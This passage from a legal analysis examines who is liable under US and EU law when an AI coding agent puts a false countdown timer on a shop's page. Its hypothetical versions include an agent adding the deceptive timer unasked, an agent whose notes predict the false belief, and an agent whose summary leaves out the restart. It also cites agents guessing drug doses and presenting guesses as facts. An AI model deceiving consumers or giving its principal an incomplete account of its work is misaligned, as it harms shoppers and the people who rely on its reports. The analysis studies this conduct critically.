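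The directive remains in force in December 2026, but on 11 November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would repeal it and move its main rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would add nearly twenty fairly specific new obligations. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that it would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, and that fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say they have yet to judge whether the proposal protects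 consumers well enough on subjects including AI agents.

### Two EU rules that fit the timer less well

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or materially impairs their ability to decide freely. It binds only platforms that publish material from their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover a shop that sells its own goods on its own site. It also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers, including a false timer aimed at consumers, even on a marketplace.

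Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The wording combines two approaches to deception, since "purposefully" suggests an aim while "or the effect" covers distortion that nobody aimed at. According to a recital (a passage in the preamble that explains the law), the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm.

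The prohibition is hard to apply to the checkout page for two reasons. First, shoppers deal with a finished page, not with the AI system, so a regulator would have to argue that the agent deploys a deceptive technique through the page it built. The text does not make clear whether this counts. Second, the prohibition requires significant harm, and a hurried purchase of a discounted lamp does not meet that requirement. A page that pushed people into ruinous loans would be more likely to meet it.

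### Supplying the means of deception

Most of these rules apply to the shop, since it displays the page and deals with consumers. A regulator can pursue the AI provider, meaning the firm that developed the model or sells the agent, only if it has grounds for holding one firm liable for what another published. Under American law, a firm that gives others the means to mislead the public can itself violate Section 5. The FTC calls this theory "means and instrumentalities" and applied it to AI in a case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing service.

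One of Rytr's AI tools wrote customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that the FTC alleged in 2024 that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In July 2025, a White House plan directed the agency to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

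The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* did not reject the theory itself. It listed three situations in which courts and the agency had recognized it, and found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them:

| Recognized situation | Why it did not fit Rytr | How it might apply to a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint alleged only that customers might have made such material with the tool | The agent wrote the false timer, and in version (a) nobody asked for it |
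| The product is inherently deceptive | The tool had legitimate uses, such as a first draft of a review | A coding agent has many legitimate uses |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews | In version (c), the order for a false timer shows what the shop plans to do |

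The order repeats Ferguson's objection that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. The objection is fair for a tool whose customers decide what to write, but less convincing for an agent that chooses to add a false timer to a shop's page without the shop's instruction. In the agent's case, a regulator could also produce a published page that misled people, which the complaint against Rytr lacked.

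It is less certain whether the AI provider has reason to know about the shop's plan in version (c). The order for the timer passed through the provider's system, but perhaps no employee read it, and the Rytr order does not address that situation. A standard based on knowledge also gives providers an incentive not to check how often their agents build false timers, because a provider that never checked could say it didn't know. The phrase "reason to know" reduces this problem only if courts read it to include what an inexpensive test would have revealed.

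### Defective products and purely financial loss

European law offers another way to hold the AI provider liable, but it is unlikely to help the shopper. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 settled. Older rules still cover earlier products. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and the manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of fault. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems, even when customers use them over the internet, and a company that provides one counts as a manufacturer.

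Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. But courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help someone without access to an agent's training records.

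The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, "pure economic loss", which is a loss of money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, does not trigger liability by itself. A shopper who pays too much because of a false clock has this kind of loss, so has no claim under the directive. Other laws, such as those on negligence or unfair practices, can still provide compensation.

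Deception can also lead to losses that the directive does cover. If an agent guessed the dose of a blood thinner, as one did in the tests by Guo and colleagues, and the patient suffered a hemorrhage, the directive would cover that kind of injury. But the preamble does not treat information as a product, and it excludes the content of digital files and mere source code. An invented patient record is probably information, so the claimant would do better to argue that the agent itself is defective because it presents guesses as facts.

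A marketplace can be liable in the manufacturer's place only if it presented the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace itself had supplied it, and also failed to name a responsible business within a month of being asked. This liability again covers only injuries and damage to property or data, so a shopper who overpaid cannot use it to recover the money.

### Judging AI by objective standards

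In fraud and some other areas of law, liability depends on a state of mind. If AI systems have none, a firm might escape liability by using an AI system to do something a person would be liable for. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close this gap with two methods courts already use for people and companies.

The law could judge what an AI program does in two ways. One is to ascribe intentions to the program, with courts presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to apply an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would do, regardless of actual intent. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, those who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to act reasonably to avoid the same harm. Where the law already sets a higher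 standard, such as a financial adviser's duty to put the client's interests first, that standard would also apply when an AI program does the work. Liability always falls on people and companies.

Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give an AI program the benefit of a subjective test, because the law's reason for considering a speaker's state of mind does not apply to it. In Counterman v. Colorado, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the speaker had some understanding of the threatening effect of the statements. Otherwise, people afraid of a wrong judgment might keep quiet about things they are entitled to say. An AI program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin consider the objection that people who read its output also have rights, and reply that the law does not excuse a human's malicious falsehoods just because readers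 might want them.

They apply the idea to defamation. When a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. The developer should choose training material with reasonable care, filter out harmful output, test and update the model, and warn its users. A person who prompts the model and publishes the result should first take reasonable steps to check it.

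These duties carry over easily to false timers. The developer should be careful about training on shop pages full of deceptive design, and should test whether its agent reproduces them. The shop should reload the page before publishing it to see whether the timer restarts. The evaluation methods in the previous section would also help a court decide what is reasonable, since a developer has little excuse for skipping a test that a simple program can run in seconds.

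Gervais and Nay think that Ayres and Balkin, who describe AI as lacking intentions, underestimate how far the law already departs from what goes on in people's minds. In their example, Lucy v. Zehmer, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant to sell. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, so courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the people behind it. They disagree with Ayres and Balkin more about what intent is than about what courts should do, since Ayres and Balkin also ascribe intentions to AI programs and hold humans liable.

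Foreseeability is a more practical worry. Both of Ayres and Balkin's methods rely on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted the particular way an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and physical injury, argues that excusing developers for this reason would put responsibility in the wrong place. The developer's argument would be weak for false timers anyway, because researchers have published counts of deceptive designs in AI-built pages, so the general type of harm is foreseeable even if a particular timer is not.

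Objective standards must also be applied to someone. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that AI agents sometimes act when no identifiable human can bear responsibility. She does not think making the agents legal persons would solve this, because companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through humans whom a court could find, question and punish. Her point applies more to an agent that sets up a shop by itself and disappears than to the checkout page, which a shop runs.

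The proposal also treats AI users more strictly than others in one respect. If an honest human programmer makes the mistake in version (e), the shop has not committed fraud, however careless it was. If an agent makes the same mistake, Ayres and Balkin's rule would hold the shop liable for fraud if it was careless. Because the presumption covers every foreseeable consequence, it would sometimes attribute an intention to mislead to an agent that had only made an error. The presumption is an acceptable way to decide who pays, but a court that applied it would not have found that the agent deceived anybody.

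### The five timers in law

The table shows how existing law, without Ayres and Balkin's proposal, applies to a shop that sells to consumers in the United States or the EU, assuming the clock would mislead reasonable shoppers.

| Version | The shop | The AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The shop asked only for a page | Breaks the consumer protection rules. Probably careless if it did not check the page. Fraud only if the owner knew the claim was false or did not care | Possibly liable for careless design, or in the US for supplying deceptive material |
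| (b) The shop asked for more sales | As in (a), but with more reason to check how the agent would raise sales | As in (a) |
| (c) The shop asked for a false timer | Breaks the consumer protection rules, and commits fraud if a shopper relies on the timer and loses money | Liable mainly if it knew, or had reason to know, what the shop planned |
| (d) The agent's notes predict the false belief | As in (b), unless someone at the shop read the notes and kept the timer, which would point to fraud | As in (a), with the notes as evidence that the harm was foreseeable |
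| (e) The restart is a bug | Breaks the consumer protection rules despite the honest mistake. Careless if a simple check would have found the bug. No fraud until the shop finds the bug and keeps it | Possibly liable for careless design if reasonable testing would have found the fault |

The shop breaks the consumer protection rules in all five versions, so a regulator who wants the clock removed does not need to know what happened inside the agent. The differences between the versions mainly affect fraud claims and the size of any penalty. None of these rules depends on whether the agent benefited or whether its training favored misleading designs, although training records could show that the developer had been careless.

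The AI provider's liability is much less certain. The shopper has no contract with the provider, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a "trader" includes anyone acting on behalf of a trader. A regulator could argue that this covers a firm whose agent builds and runs a shop's pages, but the provider would reply that it only sells software to businesses.

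A marketplace that only hosts the shop's page has the strongest protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for users' illegal material if it is unaware of the material and acts quickly once it finds out. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. Neither law is likely to protect a marketplace that has its own coding agent add false timers to sellers' pages, because the timers would be the marketplace's own work.

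A shop that pays a fine because of a timer it never requested may want the AI provider to reimburse it. Whether it can recover the money depends largely on their contract, which may limit the provider's liability. The shop would have the strongest case if the agent's summary left out the restart, because it could then argue that the provider's product had misled it.
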